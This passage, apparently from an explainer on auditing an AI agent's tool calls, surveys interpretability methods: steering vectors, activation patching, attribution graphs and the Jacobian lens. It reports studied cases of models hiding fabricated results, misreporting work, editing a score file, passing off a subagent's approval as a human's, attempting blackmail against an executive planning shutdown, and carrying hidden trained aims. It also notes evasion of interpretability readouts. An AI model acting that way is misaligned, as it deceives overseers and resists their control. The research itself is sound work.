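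Esakkiraja and colleagues used a similar change to push models toward or away from calling a tool at all. With reasoning on and the strongest push, between 11% and 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without the push, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With the push, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the tool was `set_volume`, and that the right action was therefore to set the volume to 100.

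The model's stated reasoning in that run poorly explains the call, because the researchers caused it. The run shows that a model can justify a choice imposed on it, but not how often its stated reasoning misses the real cause when nobody interferes. The experiment is also weaker evidence than it seems that the models decide first and reason afterwards. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote, so it may also have influenced the call by changing the reasoning.

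Such findings may not hold in a different scaffold. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) found one component that affects tool calling in general and others that are specific to a tool or a scaffold. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found irregular patterns from tool to tool, which it attributes to models reading about their tools in the context instead of learning them in training. If the shop rewrote its tool descriptions, its auditor would probably have to rebuild and retest the vectors.

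### Tracing the parts involved

Circuit tracing tries to identify the parts of the network that produce a result and how they connect. One technique, activation patching, works like this:

1. Run the model on a message that leads to `search_policy`, and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on a message that leads to `issue_refund`.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one component's output with the stored one.
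4. Measure how far the model's preference moves toward `search_policy`, and repeat for the other components.

When Wu and colleagues did this on Gemma 3 4B, two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) had the largest effects. The strongest head accounted for only about 9% of the summed effect of all heads, and the strongest in Qwen 3 4B accounted for less than 2%. They write that they found components that carry the preference, "not a complete circuit".

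An attribution graph estimates how much each internal feature contributed to one particular output. These features are patterns in the model's activations that a separate program has learned to pick out. For the day-33 refund, the graph might show a path from the customer's capital letters, through a feature for anger, to the `issue_refund` call. This comes closer to explaining the run under audit than a replay or a probe does. But the graph only approximates the network's computation, and somebody has to work out what each feature stands for, usually from examples of text that activate it. If they label a feature wrongly, the resulting explanation of the refund will be plausible but false.

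### Words read from Claude's activations

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's own Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, turns the activations at a given point into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they computed how a small change in the activations *h* at one token *t* affects the final layer at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

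$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying a layer's activations by *J*ℓ, and then by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging is meant to separate what the model could output about its situation from what it is about to output.

Several of the examples come from agents at work:

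| What the agent did | Words near the top of the list |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 left fabricated search results out of its answer | "fake", "injection", "fraud" |
| Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and didn't say so | "hiding", "secret" |
| Opus 4.6 edited a score file when asked to improve a system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Opus 4.6 presented a subagent's approval as a human's | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

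The model never mentioned the fabricated results and reported made-up findings instead. A log would show the results going in and an unrelated answer coming out. The lens suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the concepts the lens showed affected the model's behaviour. They put Sonnet 4.5 in a staged situation where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When they removed the directions for these and related words from the activations, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Part of the model's good behaviour therefore depended on recognizing the test. Replaying a more realistic scenario might have suggested the same thing, but it wouldn't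 have located the recognition inside the model.

Besides catching these hidden influences, the method found traces of hidden aims in two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. In one, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared even on neutral prompts such as a multiplication problem, but they never appeared in a version of the model trained without the hidden aim.

It is harder to judge how much the lens misses. The part of the activations it describes accounts for at most 10% of their variance, but it matters more than that figure suggests for what a model can report. In one experiment, swapping this part of a concept's representation brought the substitute into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder. But Sonnet 4.5 still classified the sentiment of a text almost as well when this part was heavily suppressed. An angry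 tone might therefore influence a refund without any word for anger appearing in the list. Gurnee and colleagues say that a well-practised misbehaviour could bypass the part they can read.

The lens's words also need checking. In the case of the tool's wrong output, "hiding" appeared before the output had come back, which Gurnee and colleagues attribute to the system prompt describing tool calls as private. An auditor who took the word as evidence that the model intended to deceive would have been wrong about that moment, though "secret" did appear right after the wrong output. The lens can show only concepts that fit in a single token, it doesn't show how they relate, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. It seems better suited to raising suspicions, which an intervention can then test, than to ruling them out.

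### Activations in system cards

Developers have begun to use methods that examine a model's internals in system cards, the reports they publish on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes attribution graphs, learned features and "activation oracles" as practical tools in its alignment assessment. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

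The card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, apparently went further and looked at activations around harmful tool calls. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the card, patterns associated with positive emotions strengthened over the five actions before a destructive call, from 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations above their usual level, while patterns associated with negative emotions and with rigour weakened. When Anthropic artificially strengthened the positive patterns, destructive calls rose by about 4%, and strengthening the others reduced them by about 5–6%. These effects are small. The patterns are named after emotions because the researchers found them by comparing activations on stories about characters with different feelings, so the results don't show that happiness caused the model to delete anything.

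Anthropic also trained an earlier version of the model to describe activations in sentences. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes, says that this model may confabulate, so Anthropic gave weight to an idea only if it recurred at several positions in the text. TechRadar quotes an Anthropic researcher who said the investigation had found "often unspoken" strategic thinking, sometimes in service of unwanted actions. If that is right, neither the logs nor the stated reasoning would have been enough to find this thinking.

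### Who has access to the weights

The shop can run replay experiments on any model it rents, for the cost of the calls. Probes, interventions and circuit tracing require the model's activations, so on a closed model only the developer and anyone it gives access can use them. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude's internals, so for now they have to rely on Anthropic's account of its own product.

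Most independent work therefore uses open-weight models, and the tool-choice studies by Wu and colleagues and by Esakkiraja and colleagues used fairly small ones. Researchers can also apply the Jacobian lens to open models, and Neuronpedia, a public website for this kind of research, hosts readouts for some of them. The shop could switch its assistant to an open-weight model and examine that one, but it couldn't use the results to explain last week's refund by a different model. Wu and colleagues tried to transfer a tool vector from one model family to another and failed.

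Wu and colleagues warn that someone with access to the activations could also change them to redirect an important tool call, leaving no sign of it in the response. The log would show an ordinary context followed by an ordinary call. To explain that call, an auditor would need a record of the change to the activations, which only the company running the model could have kept.
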